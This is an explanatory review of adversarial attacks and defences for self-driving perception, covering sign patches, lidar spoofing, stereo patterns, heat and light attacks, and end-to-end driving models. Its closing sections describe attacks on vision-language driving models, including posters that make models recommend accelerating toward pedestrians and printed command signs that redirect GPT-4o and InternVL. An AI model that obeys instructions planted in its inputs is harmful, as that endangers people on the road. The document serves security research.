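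That figure is not fully proved, because Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover the patch but not that their voting rule then picks the right label. If the copies disagree, the rule chooses a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose the six copies with the patch hidden give the correct label, and the patch fools all the others except one. The correct label then appears seven times, so the rule picks the majority label, which is wrong. It is also unclear whether the single round takes less computation, since the paper's formula gives at least 1,176 masked copies per picture for these settings. Until someone proves that the voting rule works, 64.9% is a better estimate of what patch certificates can achieve on ImageNet.

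### Traffic signs are harder

A partly covered dog is usually still recognisable, but the whole meaning of a traffic sign may lie in a few square centimetres. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. If a 75 cm sign fills the picture, the patch is about 12 cm across, large enough to contain McAfee's strip of tape.

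With an ordinarily trained network, the defence certified at most 4.8% of the signs. The smaller of the two networks had an error rate of about 3% when a mask covered the edge of the picture and 50% to 59% when it covered the centre. The defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures with pairs of masks, placing extra masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the better network, and accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They used 2,000 test pictures, trained each network once and tried only digital patches.

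It isn't clear how many of the newly certified pictures are speed limits, and training can't solve the problem completely. If two masks hide everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, no network can reliably tell them apart. Each mask is also nearly twice as wide as the patch, so the defence hides more of the sign than an attacker could.

### Fast enough for a car?

A car's camera may record 30 frames a second. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how many pictures a second several patch defences could classify on one workstation graphics card, and introduced a faster defence. The first part of its network processes narrow strips of the picture separately, so a patch can affect only some of the internal values. The defence runs this part once, then masks the internal values instead of the pixels and repeats only the later part of the network, which is tiny in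 the fastest version.

| Defence, on ImageNet with a 2% patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 190 |
| PatchCURE, slower version | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58 |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, strongest version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

A certified classifier can run fast enough for driving, but only by giving up some accuracy and much of the protection. If a classifier processes only two pictures a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 7 metres between results. The PatchCleanser paper suggests using the defence on only some of the frames in a video, which might be enough for a sign that stays in view for four seconds. None of these processing speeds was measured on a car's onboard computer, and the PatchCURE paper leaves tests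 on such hardware to future work.

A guaranteed warning is easier to provide than a guaranteed label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to pictures that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the network misclassifies. In the PatchCURE comparison, an older warning method had a certified accuracy of 74.3%, but about a quarter of unaltered pictures got a wrong label or a false alarm. An attacker can also set off the alarm at will. These alarms may be acceptable if a driver can take over, but a driverless taxi still has to decide what to do.

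### Certifying a detector

All the certificates so far are for classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's masks to pictures with several labels, such as "car" and "pedestrian", but a self-driving car also needs to know where those objects are. *LipSSD* (2026) explains that detectors are harder to certify because the number of boxes varies from picture to picture and the software then discards some of them. The paper tests its own detector against attacks but doesn't certify it.

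*Detection as Regression* (2020) presents the first certified defence for detectors, a version of randomised smoothing. It runs the detector on noisy copies of the picture and takes the median of the results instead of a vote, because a small change to the picture can move the median by only a limited amount. As with ordinary smoothing, the guarantee covers only changes up to a certain overall length, and the paper leaves patches to future work.

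*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against patches that hide objects. The defence draws evenly spaced lines across and down the picture and runs the detector twice for each line, blanking out a different side each time. If a line misses the patch, the patch is completely blanked out in one of the two runs. The defence keeps the objects found in any run and removes duplicates, so a patch can't hide an object that the detector can recognise from the side without the patch.

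The only earlier certified defence against hiding patches certified about 30% of the objects in VOC, a standard set of photographs, and about 10% in the harder COCO set, when the patch covered 1% of the picture and was far from the object. ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects and lost about one percentage point of ordinary performance. An object counts as detected if a box with the right label covers enough of it, even if the box is the wrong size, so a car might still misjudge the object's position.

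ObjectSeeker's guarantee also covers only hiding attacks. Because the defence keeps objects found in any run, a false stop sign that fools the detector in just one run could end up in the output. The defence may therefore make appearing attacks easier.

### Outside the limit

A certificate applies only if the attacker uses no more patches, and no larger ones, than the defender prepared for. A single-patch certificate would therefore not cover the pair of stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign. Preparing for a larger patch lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, from 62.1% to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one of 112 by 112. Defending against several patches is harder still. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

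The size limit is hard to choose on a road, because a sticker's size in pixels depends on its distance. With the camera in the earlier example, the whole sign is only 25 pixels wide at 30 metres. If the defence worked on the whole frame, one of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks would hide the sign. The defender would first have to find the sign and crop the picture to it, and an attacker might interfere with that step. Posters that cover a whole sign and light projected across it don't fit a small-patch limit.

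A certificate for a classifier also does not cover the rest of the car. The detector might miss the sign, the tracker might lose it, or the planning software might respond badly to a correct label.

Certified accuracy also describes only a set of test pictures. To certify a picture, PatchCleanser needs the correct label and an unaltered version, and a moving car has neither. Its designers say they don't aim to guarantee the result for any individual picture in use. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certifying pictures that already contain a patch, once a system is in service.

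To be useful on the road, a certificate would have to cover a car's whole approach to a sign and state its size limit in centimetres. For example, a maker might prove that no sticker up to 10 cm across, anywhere on a stop sign, can keep the car from detecting the sign in time to brake. At 30 mph a car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the proof would have to hold while the sign was still less than 50 pixels wide. The detector would also have to run at full speed on the car's own computer and stay accurate on ordinary roads.

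This proof would be easier if the car remembered signs, because the guarantee would have to hold only long enough for the car to store the sign. It would be harder to prove that a car will never accept a false sign, because that guarantee would have to hold for the whole drive.

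## Do more cameras, lidar and radar protect a car?

Nobody can yet prove that a camera's model will find every sign and pedestrian in time, but carmakers can add sensors that fail in different ways. A sticker, poster or projected picture changes what a camera records, but it doesn't have the shape of the object it imitates. Lidar measures shape by timing how long laser pulses take to come back. The distance to an object is half that time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has hit something 15 metres away. If the camera's detector finds a pedestrian 15 metres ahead but the lidar's pulses carry on to the road behind, at least one of them is wrong.

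### Projected phantoms

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a person onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, and Autopilot slowed the car from 18 to 14 mph. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) When they inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, Autopilot stopped the car in the road. A Mobileye 630, a camera system that drivers can add to an ordinary car, reported projected signs as real.

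Lidar would have recorded only a flat road or a flat screen. The Tesla had no lidar, but it had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nobody where the pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues suspected that the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and braked for anything that one sensor detected. That policy is reasonable for pedestrians, who reflect radar weakly, but it means a second sensor gives no protection against phantoms.

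Nassi and colleagues' defence needed only the camera. Four small neural networks checked whether an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings looked right, and a fifth step combined their outputs. In their tests, the defence caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

### How the car settles disagreements

Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of fooling the camera and a 10% chance each of fooling the lidar and the radar, and the three are independent. The attacker's chance of success then depends on how the car settles disagreements between its sensors.

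| The car reacts to an object if | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects it | 60% | 60% |
| The camera or the lidar detects it | 6% | 64% |
| The camera and the lidar both detect it | 64% | 6% |
| At least two of the three sensors detect it | 12% | 12% |

With two sensors, any simple rule that makes one kind of attack harder makes the other slightly easier, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose the easier attack. A majority vote among three sensors works well against both kinds, but only for things that all three can detect, which excludes the lettering on signs.

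In many newer systems, one trained network merges the camera and lidar data, and training rather than a written rule determines how much weight each gets. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024) attacked six such networks through the camera alone and degraded all of them. In one test, the detection score of a target object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, although the attack did not change the lidar data. That data still contained the information needed to find the object, but the network had learned to rely too heavily on the camera.

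### One object against two sensors

The percentages in the table also assume that an attack on one sensor doesn't affect the others. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They made small changes to the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. The shape determines both where the lidar's pulses land and how light and shadow appear in the camera's picture, so the researchers could search for one shape that lowered the detection scores for both sensors.

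The fusion software of open-source driving systems failed to detect the altered objects in more than 90% of cases. The researchers also 3D-printed some of the objects and recorded them with a real camera and lidar. In a simulator, the car hit the object every time. However, the researchers had full knowledge of the software, and they didn't drive a real car towards a printed object. Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 study that went further, with objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar together.

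An attacker may not need to fool both the camera and the lidar. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, because everything along one line of sight appears at the same spot in the image. Suppose a real car is 20 metres ahead and an attacker's laser creates false lidar points 35 metres ahead in the same direction. The false points fall inside the box around the real car in the camera image, so the data from the two sensors appear consistent, and the software may place the car too far away.

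Hallyburton and colleagues named this the frustum attack in 2022, after the pyramid-shaped space behind a bounding box in the camera image. In their tests, older lidar attacks, which put false points in empty space, failed to disrupt camera-lidar fusion. The frustum attack affected all eight perception algorithms they tested, including those that used fusion. Fusion stopped attacks that ignored the camera but failed against one designed to account for it, much as other defences failed against adaptive attacks.

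### How much of the research covers fusion

Few studies attack systems that combine sensors. Khan and colleagues selected 48 of 124 papers on attacks against automated vehicles' perception, all 48 published between 2019 and 2025. Only 7 attack systems that combine sensors, and some of those interfere with just one sensor. In 41 of the 48, the attacker changes what reaches a sensor. Fifteen include some real-world testing. The review sorts the attacks into 20 methods according to what the attacker uses (a patch, a solid object or a false signal), which part of the perception software it affects, and the physical principle behind it.

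Sixteen of the papers recommend combining sensors as a defence, often without checking whether it would stop the attack in question. Khan and colleagues blame this partly on a widespread assumption that redundancy by itself makes a system secure. Testing this defence is also difficult, because researchers need a closed track, equipment that can act on several sensors at once, and access to commercial software that few companies share.

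Khan and colleagues then proposed a combined attack and simulated its effects by pasting photographs of pedestrians into recorded street scenes and adding a matching cluster of lidar points at the same position. In the example they show, the detector found the phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

This is weak evidence about fusion. The detector was PointPillars, which Khan and colleagues call a fusion model in this experiment but list elsewhere among lidar algorithms. If it used only the lidar points, the pasted photograph made no difference to the score. Khan and colleagues also assumed that an attacker could produce both signals, though they list reasons why that is hard. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so an invisible projection would need far more power. The two signals would also have to arrive within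 about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, in which time a car at 50 km/h moves up to 70 centimetres.

### How stereo cameras measure distance

Some vehicles, and many drones and robots, measure distance with a second camera because it is cheaper than lidar. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears in a slightly different place in each picture. The difference, measured in pixels, is called the disparity. If the focal length in pixels is *F* and the distance between the lenses, known as the baseline, is *B*, the distance to the object is

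$$D=\frac{F\times B}{\text{disparity}}$$

If the focal length is 700 pixels and the baseline is 0.12 metres, the top of the fraction is 84, so a disparity of 8.4 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

To find the disparity, the software takes a small piece of the left picture and slides it along the same row of the right picture. At each position it calculates a cost, which is low when the two pieces look alike, and it chooses the position with the lowest cost. This works well on most surfaces because a scratch, a shadow or an edge matches in only one place. On a striped surface, each stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

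$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

where *C* is the cost of matching point *x* at disparity *d*, *s* is the number of pixels after which the pattern repeats, and *n* is any whole number. If the pattern repeats every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and get a disparity of 4.4 instead of 8.4. The object then seems to be about 19 metres away. A mistake in the other direction gives 12.4 pixels, or 6.8 metres.

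On a real object, the stripes look wider as the car approaches. A pattern that repeats every 4 pixels at 10 metres has a real spacing of about 5.7 centimetres, and the same pattern gives these results at other distances:

| Real distance | Correct disparity | Pattern repeats every | Matched one stripe too low | Matched one stripe too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.2 pixels | 2 pixels | 38.2 m | 13.5 m |
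| 10 m | 8.4 pixels | 4 pixels | 19.1 m | 6.8 m |
| 5 m | 16.8 pixels | 8 pixels | 9.5 m | 3.4 m |

The false distance is always the same multiple of the real one, about 1.9 or 0.68, so a tracker has no sudden jump between frames to detect. But the apparent speed is wrong by the same factor. At a multiple of 1.9, if the car goes from 20 metres away to 10 in one second, the obstacle seems to get 19 metres closer. A radar that measured the speed directly would give a different result.

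### The stripes in practice

The software can still get the distance right when several possible matches score equally well. *DepthVanish* reports that simply repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect, and the software measured 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The patch's edges and surroundings may give the software enough information to find the right match.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, report much more success with simple repeating patterns, such as stripes. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample a scene into pixels and to their calibration, which lines up the two pictures. Both steps can make the pattern look slightly different in each picture, which may be enough to make a false match score better than the true one. The attacker can then control the false distance quite finely without using a gradient or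 knowing any machine learning.

The researchers tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines a stereo camera with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The errors also affect neural networks, which estimate depth differently but still have to match the two pictures. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) adds that the pattern can be small and that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident.

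In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The test vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the vehicle ahead was closer than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The researchers repeated the attack in the CARLA simulator at speeds of up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second.

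This is stronger evidence than a misread frame, because a physical pattern led to a braking decision. However, the test used a research vehicle on the university's own track, not a production car. Unneeded braking is also easier to cause than a collision. Making an obstacle seem farther away could lead to a collision, but only if the attacker kept up the illusion until it was too late to stop and the car had no working radar or lidar to show the true distance.

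Existing defences didn't stop the attack, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues designed a new defence that uses the similarity scores from the matching step. On an ordinary surface, one match is clearly better than the rest. On stripes, several are almost equally good, and the software can detect this and avoid choosing a false match. The researchers also modified neural networks to respond differently to repeating patterns. This deals with the cause of the error and would help with fences too. But if the software can only detect that a distance is unreliable, the car still needs another sensor to determine whether to brake.

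Stereo cameras have other weaknesses. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two strong lights, each brighter to a different lens. The software mistook them for a single light and detected a nearby obstacle that wasn't there. *Cheating Stereo Matching* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) covered a whole object with camouflage instead of adding a patch, so that stereo models got its depth wrong from different viewpoints. In one version, the object blended into the background in the depth estimate.

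### Flashing lights

Other attacks exploit how a camera builds its picture before any detector receives it. Many cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas by taking several short and long exposures in quick succession and merging them into one picture. This technique, called temporal HDR (high dynamic range), works only if the lighting stays much the same from one exposure to the next.

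Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that condition with a pulsed light that lit some exposures more strongly than others. The merged picture could then be darker than it would have been without the light. Half of the frames on an iPhone 16 Pro, and a third on a Wyze security camera, were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured brightness. Other cameras made the picture brighter instead. One camera without temporal HDR also darkened by at least half in 27% of frames, so merged exposures don't explain the whole effect.

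Domeke and colleagues also tried the pulsed light on OpenPilot's camera in a parked car. A traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter. OpenPilot normally showed a blocked path when one of these was in front of it, but under the pulsed light it showed no path. The researchers could see only the display, so they don't claim that OpenPilot's detector or planning software failed.

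The light was 3 metres from the camera and pointed straight at it. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a fifth of a second. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond 10 metres and almost disappeared in daylight. A roadside attacker probably could not do much with this against a moving car, though a light on the vehicle in front would stay in range for longer in slow traffic.

As a defence, Domeke and colleagues compared the exposures and discarded any that didn't fit with the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, this removed the corrupted exposure every time and cut the typical error in brightness from 60% to 13%. Each scene had only one corrupted exposure, always the longest. The check took about 0.11 seconds, or three frames at 30 frames a second.

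The flashing lights of emergency vehicles can disrupt detection without any attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) examined this after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. The lights made detectors' confidence in a nearby car rise and fall, sometimes below the detection threshold. The paper doesn't show that this caused the crashes. Its proposed software raised the average confidence of two detectors by 0.20. Lidar supplies its own light and should be much less affected, so adding it could help a great deal.

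### Heat

Thermal cameras, which some developers of driverless vehicles have added for night and fog, record heat instead of visible light. A typical one measures at least 16,000 levels of intensity, which its software compresses to the 256 levels that the detector takes as input. If a scene runs from 10 to 40 °C and the software spreads the 256 levels evenly, a person 10 degrees warmer than the background stands out by about 85 levels. If an attacker adds a lamp at 300 °C, the 256 levels must cover 290 degrees, and the person stands out by only about 9 levels.

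Real thermal cameras use more sophisticated methods to preserve contrast, but Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, found that these methods behave much like the simple one when temperatures in a scene already vary widely. They also found that a heat source in view while the camera recalibrates, which happens every few minutes, can leave a ghost image for minutes after the source is gone. A third weakness, in the lens and shutter, creates false shapes by reflection.

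In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the thermal detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and detected obstacles that weren't there in up to 91%. The loss of contrast cut the average precision of pedestrian detection by 50% in the thermal detectors and by 45% in two models that combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one. Heat doesn't change what the ordinary camera records, but adding that camera helped very little, perhaps partly because an ordinary camera is of little use in the dark.

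Changes to the camera's processing reduced the 50% loss to 4%. According to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026), these defences are fast enough to run in real time, but makers would have to build them into software that only they control.

### False laser pulses at driving speed

Lidar is the natural check on the cameras, but an attacker can interfere with it by firing laser pulses at it. These pulses can create points where there is nothing or drown out the reflections from a real object. For years, the main doubt about these attacks was whether they were practical, because researchers had done them only at short range in controlled conditions, and hitting a small sensor on a moving car is difficult.

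Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) largely answered that objection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. Their system tracked the car and aimed the laser automatically. It worked from as far as 110 metres away, and it hid objects from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h at least 96% of the time, until the car was within its 20-metre braking distance. The attack also worked on newer lidars that mark their own pulses to reject others, although the attacker had to know the sensor's scan timing.

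The remaining limits on this attack are cost and skill. It needs tracking equipment and detailed knowledge of one lidar model, whereas McAfee's attack needed a strip of tape. The lidar attack also leaves the cameras working, so a car that braked for anything its cameras detected could still stop in time.

### What a second sensor caught and missed

The tests with more than one source of data give a mixed picture.

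| Attack | What the other sensor still recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian | Radar: no obstacle | The Tesla slowed down |
| False lidar points in empty space | Camera: no object | Fusion resisted |
| False lidar points behind a real object | Camera: an object in that direction | Fusion misled |
| Camera-only attack on six fusion networks | Lidar: the object's shape | All six degraded |
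| Heat lamp near a pedestrian | Ordinary camera: an unaltered view | Precision fell by 45% instead of 50% |
| Specially shaped object | Both sensors affected | Undetected in over 90% of cases |

Only the last attack altered the data from both sensors. In most of the other failures, one sensor still had data that could have exposed the attack, but the software didn't use it to do so. A car with more sensors therefore also needs a step that looks for contradictions between them, such as a pedestrian with no lidar points or an obstacle whose apparent speed doesn't match the radar measurement.

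A check for contradictions between sensors is hard to tune because sensors often disagree without any attack. Rain scatters laser pulses, low sun blinds cameras, and radar picks up metal drain covers. If the check raised a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000, a car recording 30 frames a second would have an alarm about every five and a half minutes. The maker could require the contradiction to last for several frames, but the car may have to react to a real pedestrian sooner than that. The check also misses any attack that leaves the sensors in agreement, as well as altered signs and lane markings.

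Nobody appears to have published a test that measures this on a production car with cameras, lidar and radar. Such a test would need a closed track, full-size objects, ordinary road speeds and a carmaker willing to share each sensor's data. The researchers would attack the camera alone, the lidar alone and then both, using attacks designed by people who knew how the car combines its data. Some attacks would hide real objects and others would make false ones appear. The researchers would record what each sensor detected and whether the car braked or steered differently.

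The most informative result would be how often the car behaves wrongly in runs where one sensor has definitely been fooled. If the car never behaved wrongly in 300 such runs, the true rate for those attacks would probably be below 1%, and the case for redundancy would be strong. If it behaved wrongly nearly as often as a car with only the fooled sensor, the extra sensors would add cost but little security.

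## Are driving models trained as a whole easier to fool?

Checking for contradictions requires outputs to compare, such as separate lists of objects from the camera and lidar detectors. An end-to-end driving model may produce no such lists. It turns sensor data directly into a control command or a planned path, which is often a row of points called waypoints. Engineers train the whole model together, so its parts exchange many numbers that help it drive but have no fixed meaning, unlike a box labelled "stop sign".

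A vision-language driving model also contains a language model like the ones behind chatbots. It can answer written questions about the scene and give reasons for its decisions, for example that the car should brake because someone is crossing. Some of these models output only text, and others also output waypoints.

Driving models trained as a whole may be easier or harder to fool than a chain of modules. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, argue that when one network handles both perception and decisions, a small change to the pictures can affect the driving in unpredictable ways. Mistakes can also build up as the car moves. But these models also give an attacker a less obvious target. A car built as a chain of modules stops at a junction because its detector found a stop sign, so hiding the sign may be enough to make it drive through. A model trained as a whole may also react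 to the line on the road, the shape of the junction and the cars waiting there. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, similarly argue that when a model uses six cameras, changing one area may leave enough information elsewhere.

### Three driving programs in a simulator

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from the CARLA leaderboard, a competition in which research teams' programs drive through a simulated town. The programs (TCP, NEAT and Rails) use cameras but no lidar. Rails's model outputs driving commands directly, NEAT's outputs waypoints, and TCP's outputs both. The attacker knew each model's internal settings but not the rest of the program, and could place one patch in the town.

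Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. On a straight road that each program normally handled, the car stopped and never finished its route. TCP stopped in all three runs, but a patch of random noise did not stop it.

These tests covered only one stretch of road, so they don't give a success rate, and results can vary greatly by location. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch made all four end-to-end planners fail on one recorded drive. Averaged over many drives, patches lowered one planner's performance by at most 3.3%. The paper attributes this small drop to the difficulty of making one patch work everywhere, noting that digital changes to the images still lowered that planner's performance substantially.

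Steering the car was much harder than stopping it. Wong and colleagues tried to send the car into the opposing lane on the straight road, and to make it miss a right turn elsewhere. At first every patch failed, even though the patches shifted the models' waypoints. In TCP and NEAT, other parts of the program were overriding the model.

One of these was a rule that used satellite positioning. TCP and NEAT receive target points along the planned route. If the waypoints lead too far from the next target, the program ignores them and steers towards the target. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the patches pushed the car out of its lane. They found that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations.

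NEAT still made the turn with its rule switched off, probably because of the controller that converts waypoints into steering. If *e* is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the waypoints, a standard controller calculates

$$\text{steering}=K_P\,e+K_I\sum e+K_D\,\Delta e$$

The three terms respond to the current angle, the angles accumulated over recent frames, and the change since the last frame. The constants *K* weight each term. When the researchers replaced NEAT's angle with a constant false one, the car did leave its lane. The controller seems to have compensated for the patch's weaker effect but could not compensate for a strong, steady one.

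The attacks therefore fooled the models but didn't always change how the car drove. A car built as a chain could have the same rule and controller, so this protection doesn't depend on how engineers train the model. But earlier research found that such rules sometimes cause driving errors when nobody is attacking, and nothing in the three programs overruled an unnecessary stop. Wong and colleagues' attacker also didn't know about the rule. An attacker who knew how far the waypoints could stray before the rule took over might be able to keep them just within that limit.

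### Steering from the vehicle in front

In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker displays patterns on the back of the vehicle ahead and can change them based on how the victim's car reacts. The goal is to bring the car to a different destination without crashing it.

The researchers tried this in CARLA on 39 routes with one to three junctions. They counted an attack as successful only if the car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination. The attack succeeded on 34 routes with TCP and 34 with SimLingo, a vision-language driving model. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Some runs failed because the simulator software crashed. The victim's car mostly drove normally during the attack. In the runs checked for violations, it ran no red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs.

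TCP was surprisingly easy to redirect, given that Wong and colleagues' steering patches had failed on it. The two groups used different versions of TCP and of the simulator, and the version in *Beyond Crash* may not have had the same satellite-positioning rule. A junction may also suit the attacker better than a straight road, because a wrong turning is still a road the car can drive on. A car that regularly compared its position with its planned route could detect the wrong turning soon afterwards. The researchers recommend such checks, using maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors.

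The researchers tested one defence, a filter that smooths the parts of each picture where brightness changes unusually sharply. It cut the attack's successes from 13 of 14 one-junction routes to 9. But in four of the five failed attacks, the car followed the attacker's route for 98% to 99% of the way and drifted off just before the end. The filter therefore barely weakened the attack, even though the researchers had not redesigned the patterns to get past it.

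Their physical test, with toy-sized cars and a phone screen, was much more limited. TCP controlled the car behind, which was supposed to go straight. In one room, the patterns made it steer 20.5 degrees left and then 13.1 degrees right on average, compared with 1.4 degrees right without a pattern. In a second room, a pattern made it steer 10 degrees right. The car had no destination, so the test measured only steering.

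### When only the cameras are under attack

Sahu and colleagues attacked two programs that combine cameras with lidar, Transfuser and Interfuser, without altering the lidar data. They simulated three camera attacks from earlier research. The first uses sound waves to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The second uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes. The third makes small digital changes to the picture that cause detectors to find objects that aren't there.

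They used the leaderboard's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, *R*, multiplied by a penalty *p* for each violation:

$$\text{score}=R\times p_1\times p_2\times\cdots$$

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

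| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Strong interference in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference in every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Blurring the picture about twice a second was enough to cut Transfuser's score to 36, the equivalent of hitting two vehicles. The lidar was still working, but the model evidently didn't use it well enough to make up for the blurred pictures.

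The interference scores follow no clear pattern. They all come from a single 1,130-metre route, and one more collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40%, so small differences in timing can matter more than the strength of the attack. Transfuser scored 0.3 because the car got stuck after less than 1% of the route, not because of any collisions.

Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its model's commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for Interfuser's generally smaller losses. But the controller's caution also made Interfuser too slow to finish the route in time without an attack, so it scored only 74.2.

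Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², which looks for inconsistencies between images from three cameras at two successive moments. It correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. It doesn't need access to the driving model's internal values, so a manufacturer could add it to an existing car.

The detector probably won't keep that perfect score against other attacks. The researchers had trained it on the same three attacks they tested. When they tried a method that hadn't learned the attacks in advance, it could partly separate the blurred pictures from normal ones, but not the other two kinds. Their attacker also didn't know about the detector, and earlier detectors did badly against attackers who did. None of the three attacks used an altered object. A printed poster looks much the same across cameras and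 frames, so a consistency check might miss it.

### Models that answer questions about the road

The contest that Zhang and colleagues describe tested vision-language driving models at a 2026 workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. It attracted 54 teams. In the final round, each team received 200 driving scenes, with pictures from six cameras and questions about objects, collision risks and what the car should do. The teams altered the pictures, and could also add text to the questions, to make two driving models answer wrongly. One of the models was hidden from them. The score for each question was

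$$(100-q)\times s\times 0.99^{k}$$

where *q* is the quality of the model's answer out of 100, *s* is the similarity of the altered pictures to the originals, from 0 to 1, and *k* is the number of characters added to the question.

One team submitted unaltered scenes and scored 36.7, so the models' answers averaged only about 63 out of 100 without any attack. The winning team scored 76.6 without adding anything to the questions. In its own tests, its altered pictures had a similarity of about 0.92 to the originals. If the similarity was the same in the contest, the quality of the answers fell to about 17.

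Those attacks altered all six pictures, which an attacker on a street could rarely do. Narrower attacks did worse, as expected if no single detection matters much. The second-placed team lost 15 to 18 points in its own tests when it altered only the areas around particular objects. The fifth-placed team put short phrases on the pictures, and its score dropped from about 59 to 41 when it used fewer phrases on the side views. The contest used still pictures, so a wrong answer had no effect on a car's movement.

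A single poster can still badly mislead a driving model. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three vision-language driving models in the CARLA simulator, with patches placed on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a concrete barrier, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without a patch, they made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. These percentages measure what the models recommended, not how often the car crashed. When the car was 10 metres from the crossing, the patch on the bus shelter took up about 5% to 7% of the picture's width.

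### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models are also vulnerable because they can follow written instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) added signs with short commands to road photographs and asked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL, what the car should do. They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. Another robot blocked the car's way, so the correct answer was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

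| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road photographs not used to design the signs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot's camera, sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot's camera, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

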